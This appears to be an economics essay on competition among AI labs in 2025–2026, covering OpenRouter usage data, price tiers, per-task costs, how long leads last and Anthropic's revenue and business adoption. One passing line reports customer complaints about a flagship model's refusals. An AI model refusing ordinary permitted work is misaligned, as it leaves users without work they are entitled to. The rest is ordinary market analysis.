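When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on February 24, usage of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell immediately, but usage of GPT-4o and of models from DeepSeek and Meta did not obviously change. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, soon passed all the models Fradkin compared it with in usage, and none of them visibly declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro also spread quickly without a visible decline among its rivals, though it remained less used than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its first version was free, with usage limits. Fradkin takes this as evidence that models differ in fit as well as quality, because rivals' usage should have dropped if everyone moved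 to the best model at a given price.

OpenRouter's total volume grew from about 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion between January and April 2025. A rival whose usage stayed flat was therefore losing market share quickly, and may have been missing out on new customers it would otherwise have won. Fradkin's charts are good evidence that few existing users left the other labs, but much weaker evidence that the labs weren't competing for new users.

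Demirer and colleagues extended these case studies and found similar patterns. In August 2025, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a huge market share within a week, helped by subsidized prices and free access in a popular coding app, while usage of Claude 4 Sonnet kept growing as before. On Azure, however, the share of firms using the two leading models fell steeply after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, though the leading models there were mostly OpenAI's own at the time.

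The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60 percent of usage, and none of them existed in February. The leading company also changed, from Anthropic to Google to xAI. But much of the turnover among models came from labs replacing their own products. In programming, for example, the most popular model went from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 to its Claude 3.7 and then Claude 4, before xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 took the lead.

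Most firms also concentrate on one model. On Azure, the share of firms using only one model in a given month fell from over 75 percent in mid-2023 to just over half in mid-2025. Most of those that used several gave more than 90 percent of their usage to a single model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. OpenRouter users seem less committed to one model. Fradkin found that the coding apps Cline and Roo Code each drew on a mix of models, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and Gemini 2.5 Pro a strong second, though each app's total combines many users who might each be loyal to one model.

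Aubakirova and colleagues grouped users by the month in which they started using a model. About 40 percent of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active in the fifth month, a far larger share than among people who started later. For GPT-4o mini, only users from the launch month stayed in large numbers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had no monthly group that did.

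The study's explanation is that a new model sometimes makes a job possible for the first time, and people with that job build their software around the model and stop looking for alternatives. If so, this is one of the better arguments for releasing early, because a lab that waits could lose those customers for good. But people who sign up in the launch month may be more serious users with a project ready, who might have stayed with whichever model they tried. Later users also had newer alternatives to choose from.

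The 40 percent figure also means that even in the loyal groups, most users had left within five months. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports less loyalty on a stricter measure. At five frontier companies, 41 to 58 percent of new OpenRouter accounts returned at some point within twelve weeks, but only 6 to 13 percent were active in the twelfth week.

### Cheap and expensive tiers

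Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, studied how prices have changed since OpenAI began selling GPT-3 in 2020. Du collected 62 prices by hand, sorted them into three tiers and estimated how long each tier's price takes to halve:

| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Time for the price to halve | Share of price variation the trend explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 19% |
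| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 31% |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 3.59 years | 3% |

The flagship figure is close to meaningless because the trend explains almost none of the variation. Du concludes that flagship prices follow new capabilities, especially those of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On average, reasoning models cost 31.5 times as much as other models in the four quarters Du compared.

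The tiers are partly defined by price, which makes this less clearly good news for a lab with a lead. A model priced below $5 doesn't count as a flagship, so a price cut can remove a model from the tier instead of lowering the tier's trend. Du's example of a mid-tier decline starts with GPT-4 at $30 in March 2023 and ends with GPT-4.1 at $2 in April 2025, but GPT-4 was the best model on sale when it came out, and Du lists it elsewhere as a flagship. Prices collapsed for buyers satisfied with 2023's best quality, but not for those who always wanted the newest and best model. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* described a similar split in August 2026, with lower tiers getting cheaper and flagship prices holding steady or falling more slowly.

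The premium for reasoning models also shows how quickly a competitor can undercut a high price. OpenAI's o1 cost $15 per million input tokens in late 2024, and in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek offered its R1 reasoning model for $0.55. Du argues that the earlier premium must have come from market power, since nobody could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive to provide. That is plausible, but DeepSeek may have had a more efficient design or accepted losses, and the two models weren't identical.

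Du also reports that the market has become less concentrated. The usual measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squared market shares in percent, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, while OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent. Concentration was much higher within particular uses on OpenRouter, where Demirer and colleagues found scores of 3,000 to 5,000 in many categories in 2025, including programming and health, and nearly 8,000 in translation. A buyer with a specific job may therefore have only two or three serious options, even though the market as a whole looks crowded.

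### Whether buyers pay for capability

Nagle and Yue (2025) found in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that closed models handled about 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in 2025. These models were priced at roughly six times as much as open ones but scored only about 10 percent higher on tests. Many buyers chose a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and scored better. Nagle and Yue estimate that moving all of those buyers to the better open model would have cut average prices by more than 70 percent.

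Those buyers were paying for something other than higher test scores. Nagle and Yue mention switching costs (what a customer loses in money, time or reliability by changing supplier), brand, trust and reluctance to use foreign models, but they couldn't separate these. Demirer and colleagues add privacy and customer support. The closed models may also have been more capable in ways the tests missed, which would be more favorable to premise 2. In an example from Fradkin, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro even though it cost more and scored lower on a coding test. Claude cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4 percent in its standard mode, while Gemini cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 percent. Programmers may have known of strengths the test didn't measure, or their tools may already have worked well with Claude.

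Some evidence links price to capability. Across 152 models, Demirer and colleagues found that each additional point on an index of eight tests was associated with a price about 4 percent higher. When they compared models from the same company, which removes most of the effect of brand, the figure was about 5 percent. But these are the prices sellers ask, whether or not many people pay them, and more capable models often cost more to run. Test scores alone explained only a tenth of the variation in prices.

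The models people use have also become more capable. On the same index, the median token on OpenRouter came from a model scoring 0.30 in January 2025 and 0.44 at the end of the year, while the average price per token stayed roughly constant. The journal version, quoted at length in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, interprets this as firms using lower prices to upgrade. The data show that buyers prefer a better model at the same price, but not whether they would pay more for one, because labs often launch a new version at the old version's price, as Anthropic did with Claude 4 Sonnet.

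Most buyers don't want the best model available. In December 2025 the top model scored above 0.7, but 90 percent of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or below. On average, programmers used the most capable models and translators used the least capable. Prices didn't follow the stakes of the work very closely. Buyers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimization but only $0.16 for legal work, which suggests that a few large customers may determine the average in some categories.

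Speed is the easiest rival explanation to isolate, because different hosts run the same open-weight model at different speeds. Demirer and colleagues found that faster hosts charged more for the same model, so this premium can't be for intelligence.

The effect of brand is harder to isolate, but labs sometimes test a model on OpenRouter under a false name. In April 2025 many users of Cline and Roo Code chose one called Optimus Alpha, which turned out to be OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They can't have chosen it for OpenAI's name, but the trial was free, so their choice doesn't show what they would have paid for the model without the brand. A lab that charged its normal price in such a trial, and then revealed the name, would learn a good deal about what its brand is worth.

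The preference for closed models has also been less stable than it looked. Demirer and colleagues wrote that open models stayed below 30 percent of tokens, but their chart shows the share rising to 45 percent in August 2025 and falling to 25 percent in December. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American labs had only 23 percent of OpenRouter's traffic, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Use of these closed models was still growing in absolute terms, so open models may have won mostly new work. If every other model on the platform cost a sixth as much per token, that 23 percent of tokens would still account for nearly two thirds of spending.

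OpenRouter's users are probably quicker than most to leave for a better or cheaper model. They are mostly app developers, often at young companies, and about half of their usage is programming. A firm that has settled on one lab has little reason to use a service built for switching, and use through a ChatGPT subscription doesn't appear in the data. If even OpenRouter's users often stay with an expensive model that scores lower on tests, a large company with a negotiated contract and months of staff training is unlikely to move because a rival is a few points ahead. But the data also exclude the labs' biggest direct customers, some of which may have enough money at stake to test every new model in the week it comes out.

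## Whether the leading lab can charge more

Premise 2 is that buyers either switch to a better model or pay more for it. Closed models rarely change price after release, so usage data provide little evidence of whether buyers pay more. But labs set a price for each new model, and they released enough models in 2026 that we can see which price differences last.

The price premium on a lab's best model can be measured against a rival's equally strong model, the lab's own cheaper model, or the cheap models that follow some months later. A lab can have one of these premiums without the others. For example, it could charge ten times as much as the cheap followers but no more than its closest rival. Its lead over that rival would then add nothing to its price.

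### Prices since 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025 at $75/$150 per million input/output tokens and withdrew it from the API within five months. Anthropic also lowered its very high Opus prices. Its *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists Opus 4.1 at $15/$75 and Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, at $5/$25.

OpenAI then raised its prices from a low base. TestingCatalog reported that GPT-5.2 cost $1.75/$14 when it came out in December 2025. By spring, GPT-5.5 cost $5/$30. The investor Tunguz (2026) argues in *The Unsustainable Subsidy* that labs cut prices when they have plenty of cash and want market share, and raise them when cash is tight.

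The main changes since then were:

| Date (2026) | Model | List price | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5 | $10/$50 | New top tier, at twice the price of Opus 4.8 |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Sol / Terra / Luna | $5/$30, $2.50/$15, $1/$6 | Announced prices |
| July | Grok 4.5 / Muse Spark 1.1 | $2/$6, $1.25/$4.25 | Cheap challengers from SpaceX and Meta |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Terra / Luna | $2/$12, $0.20/$1.20 | Cuts of 20% and 80% |
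| August | Claude Sonnet 5 | $2/$10 | Introductory price becomes permanent |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $4/$20 | Temporary cut of 20% on input and 33% on output |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | $10/$50 | New top tier, at Fable's price |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4/$20 | 20% below Opus 5 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol / Luna | $2/$10, $0.10/$0.50 | Half or less of the GPT-5.6 prices |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8/$40 | 20% below Fable 5.1 |
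| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8/$40 | 20% below GPT-6 Astra |
| November 18 | Gemini 4 Neon | $3/$15 | 25% below Gemini 4 Carbon's standard price |

### Why list prices mislead

An agent rereads its instructions, files and earlier steps each time it acts, so most of its input is cached (text the system has already stored). Labs charge far less for cached input. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a test report from an independent firm, records about 100 input tokens for every output token.

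Take an invented job with 10 million input tokens, 97 percent of them cached, and 100,000 output tokens. In September, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the same list price, but Anthropic charged $0.25 per million cached tokens and OpenAI charged $1. The job would have cost $10.43 on Fable and $17.70 on Astra. By late November both list prices had fallen to $8/$40, and cached tokens cost $0.20 and $0.40. The same job would then have cost $8.34 on Fable and $10.28 on Astra. Both list prices fell by 20 percent, but the bill for Astra fell by 42 percent. (This ignores a small charge for storing the text, and it assumes that both models use the same number of tokens, which they don't.)

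Models also reason at different lengths before they answer. Fable 5.1 cost 20 percent more per task than Fable 5, even though its list price was the same and Anthropic had cut its price for cached input by 75 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026). Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, also differ. If one lab's tokenizer turns a document into 1 million tokens and another's turns it into 1.3 million, a price of $8 per million tokens at the second lab comes to $10.40 for that document.

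Prices also depend on how quickly customers need results. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists discounts on GPT-6.2 Astra of 30 percent for background jobs that can wait two hours and 40 percent for those that can wait eight. Anthropic charges double for a mode of Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast. Many people pay no token price. Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026) reported that OpenAI left subscription prices alone when it cut Sol's price for developers in August. ChatGPT Plus subscribers later got GPT-6 Astra within their existing allowance, so those who stay under the limit pay nothing extra for the best model.

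Cost per task is a better guide because it includes all the tokens a model uses, but it depends heavily on the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* puts that model's cost at $1.67 per task in early September. By the end of the month, the firm's figure was $3.26 on a newer set of tests, though token prices were the same. Only figures from the same version of the tests are comparable.

Even cost per task leaves out the staff time that failures waste. The PitchBook analyst Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, included it with this formula, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and F is the cost of a failure:

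Cost per completed task = (cost per attempt + F × (1 − p)) / p

In July, Rolfes estimated the cost of completing a task with 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens. An attempt cost 60 cents on Claude Opus 4.8 and 13 cents on Meta's Muse Spark. Rolfes assumed that Opus succeeds 90 percent of the time and Muse Spark 75 percent, and that each failure costs $17, or about ten minutes of an employee's time. A completed task then costs $2.56 on Opus and $5.83 on Muse Spark. At these success rates, Opus is cheaper whenever a failure costs more than $2.24.

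The formula is sound, but the result depends on assumed success rates. Muse Spark would match Opus's cost if it succeeded 87.6 percent of the time. Rolfes assumes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeds 88 percent of the time, which lets it finish the task for $2.62. Opus is six cents cheaper because its assumed success rate is two points higher.

### The premium over an equally strong rival

For part of the summer, Fable 5 cost nearly 80 percent more per task than a model that tested about as well. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines tests of coding, science, office work and factual knowledge. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Fable 5 scored 60 on it at $2.75 per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 at $1.54. However, the index may not have measured what Fable's customers wanted, and a list price doesn't show how many people paid it.

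OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra at the same price as Fable. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, called the model "clearly OpenAI's Fable competitor". OpenAI could have undercut Anthropic, but it charged 2.5 times the current price of GPT-5.6 Sol, its best model until then. OpenAI argued that Astra needed fewer tokens and fewer retries, so each task would cost less.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra matched Fable 5 at coding for less than half the cost per task. But on the broader Intelligence Index, Astra scored no higher than Sol and five points below Fable 5.1.

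Forkast argues that the identical prices were deliberate, because both companies were preparing to go public and a price war would have hurt the margins that investors wanted to see. This is a guess about motives, but matching a rival's high price is what we would expect if both sellers preferred to keep prices up, whereas Bertrand's theory predicts that they would undercut each other.

The restraint lasted about two months. On November 9 Anthropic cut the price of its top model to $8/$40, and eight days later OpenAI did the same. Economic theory predicts that competitors with nearly equal products will end up charging similar prices, but falling costs might explain the cuts just as well.

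Neither company's launch statement settles this. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic advertised output up to 30 percent faster than before, which may or may not mean lower computing costs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasizes better results with fewer output tokens. Using fewer tokens lowers a customer's bill even if the price per token stays the same, so it doesn't explain a lower price per token.

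Costs alone probably didn't set the prices, because two companies with different models and different computers would be unlikely to arrive at the same pair of prices twice in under three months. A change in OpenAI's pricing is a smaller sign that the labs watch each other. OpenAI charged eight times as much for output as for input on GPT-5.2, and six times as much on GPT-5.5. Since August it has charged five times as much on its flagships, the ratio that Anthropic uses for nearly all its models.

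OpenAI therefore seems to have cut its price to match Anthropic's cut. Anthropic moved first, so its cut needs a different explanation. In *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, Forlini (2026) points to slowing revenue growth and to reports that OpenAI's Codex was winning programmers with lower prices. Anthropic may well have been able to cut its price without any fall in costs. Rolfes estimated in July that serving a frontier model costs $6 to $8 per million output tokens. At $7, the margin on output would be 86 percent at the old price and 82 percent at the new one. The biggest models probably cost more to run, but they would have to cost several times more before Anthropic needed lower costs to make a 20 percent cut.

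Google seems to be an exception because its token prices are lower, but its models have tended to use more tokens, which can offset the difference. Gemini 4 Neon costs $3/$15, well under half the price of Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents it as frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost. In September, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra had equal scores, and Argon's standard token prices were probably also well below Astra's. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Argon averaged 62,000 output tokens per task and Astra 27,000. At Google's standard price, Argon cost $3.98 per task and Astra $3.26. A half-price launch offer reduced Argon's cost to $1.99, but only selected users could get it.

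By November 18, Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with about 62 and Gemini 4 Neon with 61. Fable cost $26.54 per task at its highest effort setting, and Neon cost $6.44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

Astra was probably much closer to Neon than to Fable. The day before Neon's release, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) listed the labs whose models no other model beat on both score and cost. Google was not on the list. Its best model then, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 60 and cost $7.76 per task at full price, so some setting of Astra or Fable must have scored at least 60 for at most $7.76 per task. It was more likely Astra, since LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) found Fable less efficient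 at its lower settings.

So OpenAI and Google probably charge similar amounts for similar work, though their list prices differ by a factor of more than two and a half, and Anthropic charges about four times as much as Google for a score a few points higher. If we treat the index scores as chances of success, Rolfes's formula makes Anthropic's Fable the cheaper choice once a failure costs more than about $300, or roughly three hours of staff time at Rolfes's rate. The scores aren't success rates, and the gap between the models could be much wider on a buyer's hardest jobs. But $300 is far above the $17 cost of failure that Rolfes used for ordinary business tasks.

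Fable 5.2 cost more than twice as much per task as Neon on Artificial Analysis' coding index but did not score higher. Neon scored 59 at $6.86 per task, and Fable 5.2 scored 58 at $15.47.

Fable's high cost per task is also poor evidence that Anthropic can charge more. Anthropic and OpenAI charge the same for uncached tokens, but Fable produced 275 million output tokens on the index tests, compared with a median of 73 million. Part of the extra money therefore pays for extra computing and isn't profit.

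### The premium over the lab's own cheaper model

Both labs have kept a wide price gap between their top two tiers. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8. The ratio rose to 2.5 when Opus 5.5 came out, and the November price cut brought it back to two. At OpenAI, Astra cost 2.5 times as much as Sol on September 3, five times as much by September 22, and four times as much after November 17.

These gaps remained even when the cheaper model was nearly as good. Over the summer Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 at $5/$25, half the price of its flagship, Fable 5. Opus 5 scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, one point above Fable, at $2.03 per task. On a coding test by the company behind Cursor, Opus 5 scored 70 percent at $8.23 per task, and Fable scored 70.5 percent at $17.32. For most developers, Opus 5 was a cheaper substitute for Fable. But *Claude Debuts Another Opus* found Fable still worth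 its higher price in some cases, because Opus 5 was worse at recalling facts and more likely to make them up.

OpenAI did the same in September. GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point below GPT-6 Astra and cost $0.72 per task instead of $3.26, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026).

Some buyers still have reason to pay more for the top model, because models with the same overall score can differ widely on particular kinds of task. In September, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had equal scores on the Intelligence Index. But *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Sol* (Popular AI, 2026) cites OpenAI's own tests, in which Astra completed 41.4 percent of a set of business workflows and Sol completed 18.1 percent. Astra's success rate was 2.3 times Sol's, which nearly justifies a price 2.5 times as high, even before counting the cost of failures. For jobs that both models can do, Popular AI calculated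 that Astra had to use less than 40 percent of Sol's tokens to be cheaper. After Sol's price halved on September 22, that threshold fell to 20 percent.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) similarly concludes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 tier won't be appreciably better than its Opus 5.5 tier for most purposes, but is the one to use for long or difficult tasks.

The gap between tiers thus fits Mussa and Rosen's account of a seller who sorts customers by how much they value quality. A monopolist would do this too, so the gap doesn't measure a lab's lead over its rivals. The second tier's low price may be better evidence of how close those rivals are, because a lab without a close rival would have little commercial reason to sell a near-equal of its flagship at half price. Anthropic also had other reasons to do so, since customers complained about Fable 5's refusals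 and data-retention rules, and Opus 5 may be cheaper to run.

### The premium over cheap followers

Within eight days in July, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot all released strong models at low prices. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 competed with Claude Opus 4.8 on some tests at a fraction of its price, and that SpaceX's Grok 4.5 competed with it on coding at less than half its price. Moonshot planned to publish the parameters of its model, Kimi K3, though it was so large that running it would be expensive.

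OpenAI cut prices on July 30, three weeks after GPT-5.6 went on sale. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) says that the company was passing on savings from running its models more efficiently. Willison (2026), writing under the same title, explains that GPT-5.6 Sol itself found computations that the system could skip, prepare in advance or run in parallel. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) adds that cheap Chinese models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices.

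OpenAI cut the price of Luna, its cheapest model, by 80 percent and the price of its middle model by 20 percent, but left Sol's price unchanged. The savings were probably real, but they don't explain why the cuts were so uneven unless efficiency improved far more for Luna. The more likely reason is that Luna faced the most competition from cheap rivals.

Sol's price fell to $4/$20 three weeks later. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the new price as a promotion. A temporary price suggests that the cut didn't come from a lasting fall in costs, and Reuters connected it with competition from Anthropic and Chinese models. In the same month, Anthropic decided to keep Claude Sonnet 5 at its introductory price after the introductory period ended. Earlier Sonnet models had cost $3/$15.

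The price gap between the leaders and the followers narrowed most in the middle of the market. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol cost five times as much as Grok 4.5 for output. By late September, GPT-6 Sol cost 1.7 times as much as Grok 4.7 for output and the same for input. At the bottom, OpenAI undercut many of the followers. GPT-6 Luna's output price of $0.50 per million tokens was less than an eighth of Muse Spark's standard price. The gap narrowed much less at the top. Even after its November cut, Fable costs more than nine times as much for output as Muse Spark did in September.

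Rolfes argues that the lowest prices can't last because they are below the cost of serving the models. If serving costs $7 per million output tokens, Muse Spark would lose 65 cents on every dollar of output it sold, and Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna would lose 17 cents. Meta can cover its losses with advertising revenue, and private lenders cover those of others.

This part of the analysis is weak because it applies the same $7 serving cost to every model, although a small model takes much less computing than a large one. Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that OpenAI later sold GPT-6 Luna for $0.50 and told VentureBeat the price was permanent. If serving Luna cost $7, OpenAI would be selling its highest-volume model at a fourteenth of cost. The calculation also leaves out what customers pay for input, which makes up about 60 percent of Muse Spark's revenue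 in Rolfes's example. Some of the cheap models may well lose money, but these figures can't show which ones.

The leaders' advantage over open-weight models also depends on how it is measured. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its index in October, the gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12. The models hadn't changed, but the tests had become harder, and 60 percent of the index now came from tests with private questions or answers. Labs can't tune their models to questions they have never seen, so the older scores may have overstated how capable the open-weight models were. If so, customers who kept paying for closed models with similar scores had noticed a difference that the older tests didn't measure.

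### Premium or commodity

Big Technology concluded from the July releases that frontier models were becoming a commodity. It expected much thinner margins, with most of the value in products built on the models. Rolfes, writing the same month, saw a price war only at the low end of the market. Rolfes expected that businesses would keep paying for the most reliable models where failures are expensive, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would keep their prices high.

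Rolfes also said the market would be in a price war after all if either company cut its flagship price by 15 percent or more before August 31. OpenAI cut the price of Sol, then its flagship, by more than 15 percent ten days before the deadline. Anthropic held its prices until the deadline, as Rolfes had thought likely, then cut the prices of Opus in September and Fable in November by 20 percent each.

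By that test, Big Technology was right. But the test doesn't account for OpenAI's launch of Astra two weeks after the Sol cut at $10/$50, which was higher than Sol's launch price. A commodity producer couldn't have introduced a new top price in the middle of a price war. Labs can still charge much more for a model that does something cheaper models can't, but only for a short time.

GPT-6 Astra shows how quickly the price of a given level of capability falls. It came out on September 3 at $10/$50. On November 17, less than eleven weeks later, GPT-6.2 Sol equaled its score on the Intelligence Index at $2/$10 and about 15 percent of the cost per task. By then Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored higher than GPT-6 Astra at a standard price of $4/$20. If OpenAI had held GPT-6 Astra back until November 17, it could hardly have charged $10/$50, except to customers whose tasks the model still did better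 than its overall score suggests.

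## Whether a lead wins customers, and how long it lasts

GPT-6 Astra kept its launch price for less than eleven weeks, and first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index changes even faster. Four models have held it since the start of September 2026:

| Model in first place | From | Days in first place | Next leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1 | 21 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
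| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | 36 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 28 | 12 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | Still first after the rival releases of mid-November | – |

A lab that delayed a new model by six weeks would have entirely missed any of the three finished spells in first place. But the table makes Anthropic's position look less secure than it was. Fable 5.1, which 24/7 Wall St. reported in first place on September 1, lost the lead to another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5. The new model was 60 percent cheaper, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026). Google then took the lead by one point, 59 to 58, with a model that only selected users could get, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Most buyers therefore still couldn't buy anything better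 than Opus 5.5 on the day Anthropic lost first place.

A lab can therefore stay ahead longer than any one of its models if it keeps replacing them. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days. Google went more than seven months without a new model above its cheap Flash class. Artificial Analysis did not count Google among the top three labs again until Gemini 4 Argon scored 23 points more than its predecessor.

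Other labs led on other measures. On Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, Google had the top two models in the week of November 9, Meta's Muse Wonder was third and Claude Opus 5.5 was fourth, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The margins were so small that someone who judged models by chatting with them would hardly notice who was ahead. Arena uses a rating scale like that of chess, and the 19-point gap between first and fourth place means that voters prefer the higher-rated model about 53 percent of the time. For Kimi K3, an open-weight model 39 points behind the leader, the equivalent figure is 56 percent.

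The lead over open-weight models is hard to state in months because it depends heavily on the test. Amodei estimated that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In late October the best open-weight contender was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It was 3 points behind Opus 5.5 on the old version of Artificial Analysis's index, which implies a score of about 55, above GPT-6 Astra's 53. By that measure Moonshot had caught up with OpenAI's flagship in under eight weeks. On the new version Kimi scored 46 and Astra 57, so Moonshot was still more than eight weeks behind. Moonshot also hadn't yet published K3.1 Pro's parameters. The best models anyone could download scored 32, below the 36 of Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's cheapest tier.

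### Anthropic's revenue and the slowdown of 2026

Anthropic's run-rate revenue grew by nearly 40 percent a month during the months when it replaced Google as the leading lab, as would be expected if customers choose the leading lab. According to Futurum Group, it rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April 2026 and $47 billion in late May.

Then Anthropic's growth slowed. Its revenue had risen 144 percent in the second quarter. In the third, it rose 47 percent to $16.956 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. The slowdown was much smaller in dollars, as Anthropic added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third.

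Mowshowitz blames the slowdown partly on weaker models. He points out that users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and that GPT-6 Astra was impressive. But Astra came out on September 3, so it can have affected only the last four weeks of the quarter. His explanation fits July and August better, when Fable 5 cost far more per task than an equally strong GPT model.

But a good deal else changed in the same months:

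- Some customers objected to the data-retention rules that came with Fable, a problem that Anthropic discusses in its own stock-market filing.
- Business use of AI depends on people being at work. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that it follows the same weekly pattern as ordinary company card spending, so summer holidays probably reduce it.
- Fable 5 was off sale for part of June. Revenue lost in June lowers the second-quarter figure, however, and makes third-quarter growth look better, so the suspension helps explain the slowdown only if customers who left then stayed away.
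- Computing capacity was scarce. Anthropic paid for $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, which a company with too few customers wouldn't need. If it was turning work away, slow growth tells us little about what buyers thought of its models.
- Anthropic cut prices, and estimated that the cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them growth would have been 52 percent (ignoring any extra use the lower prices encouraged).

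Customers' AI spending also grows more slowly as they mature. *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, 2026), by the lead economist of the corporate-card company Ramp, reports that a typical firm's AI spending grows 23.6 percent a month in its first year and 6.8 percent a month by month eighteen. Those rates compound to 89 percent and 22 percent a quarter, a drop that requires no change in anyone's models. Many of Anthropic's business customers had joined since January, so its growth would have slowed somewhat whatever OpenAI released.

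Ramp's figures for October suggest that growth in spending had slowed across the whole market. Spending on OpenAI's tokens rose 2.1 percent, and spending on Anthropic's rose 0.5 percent (Kharazian 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). If weak models had been Anthropic's main problem, OpenAI would probably have grown quickly at its expense. Total AI spending rose 1.65 percent while the average price per token fell 21 percent, so customers were probably buying over a quarter more tokens for about the same money.

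In November, customer spending rose 5.5 percent at Anthropic and fell 6.2 percent at OpenAI. Fable 5.2 took first place on November 9, so this is what we would expect if spending shifts to the leading lab within weeks. But both changes could have happened without any customers switching. OpenAI's price cuts reduced the bill for the same work, and Fable 5.2 uses so many tokens that existing customers who tried it would have spent more. And in October, OpenAI grew faster even though Anthropic held first place for most of the month. Weaker models probably account for part of the third-quarter slowdown, but we can't say how much.

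### Business customers

The Ramp AI Index is the longest monthly record of which labs businesses pay. According to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), it covers more than 85,000 American businesses. It counts a firm as a lab's customer if the firm paid the lab anything that month, so a firm that spends $20 counts as much as one that spends $2 million.

| Month | Pay Anthropic | Pay OpenAI | Pay for any AI |
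|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% | 44.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% | 46.8% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% | Over 50% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | 56.8% |

The first row comes from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic's share rose 15 points between January and April, when its models were at or near the top and OpenAI's were not. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* mentions frequent outages in that period, which evidently didn't deter many buyers. OpenAI's share fell almost four points, then rose more than eight in the six months after GPT-5.5 came out in late April. The timing fits premise 2 fairly well for both labs.

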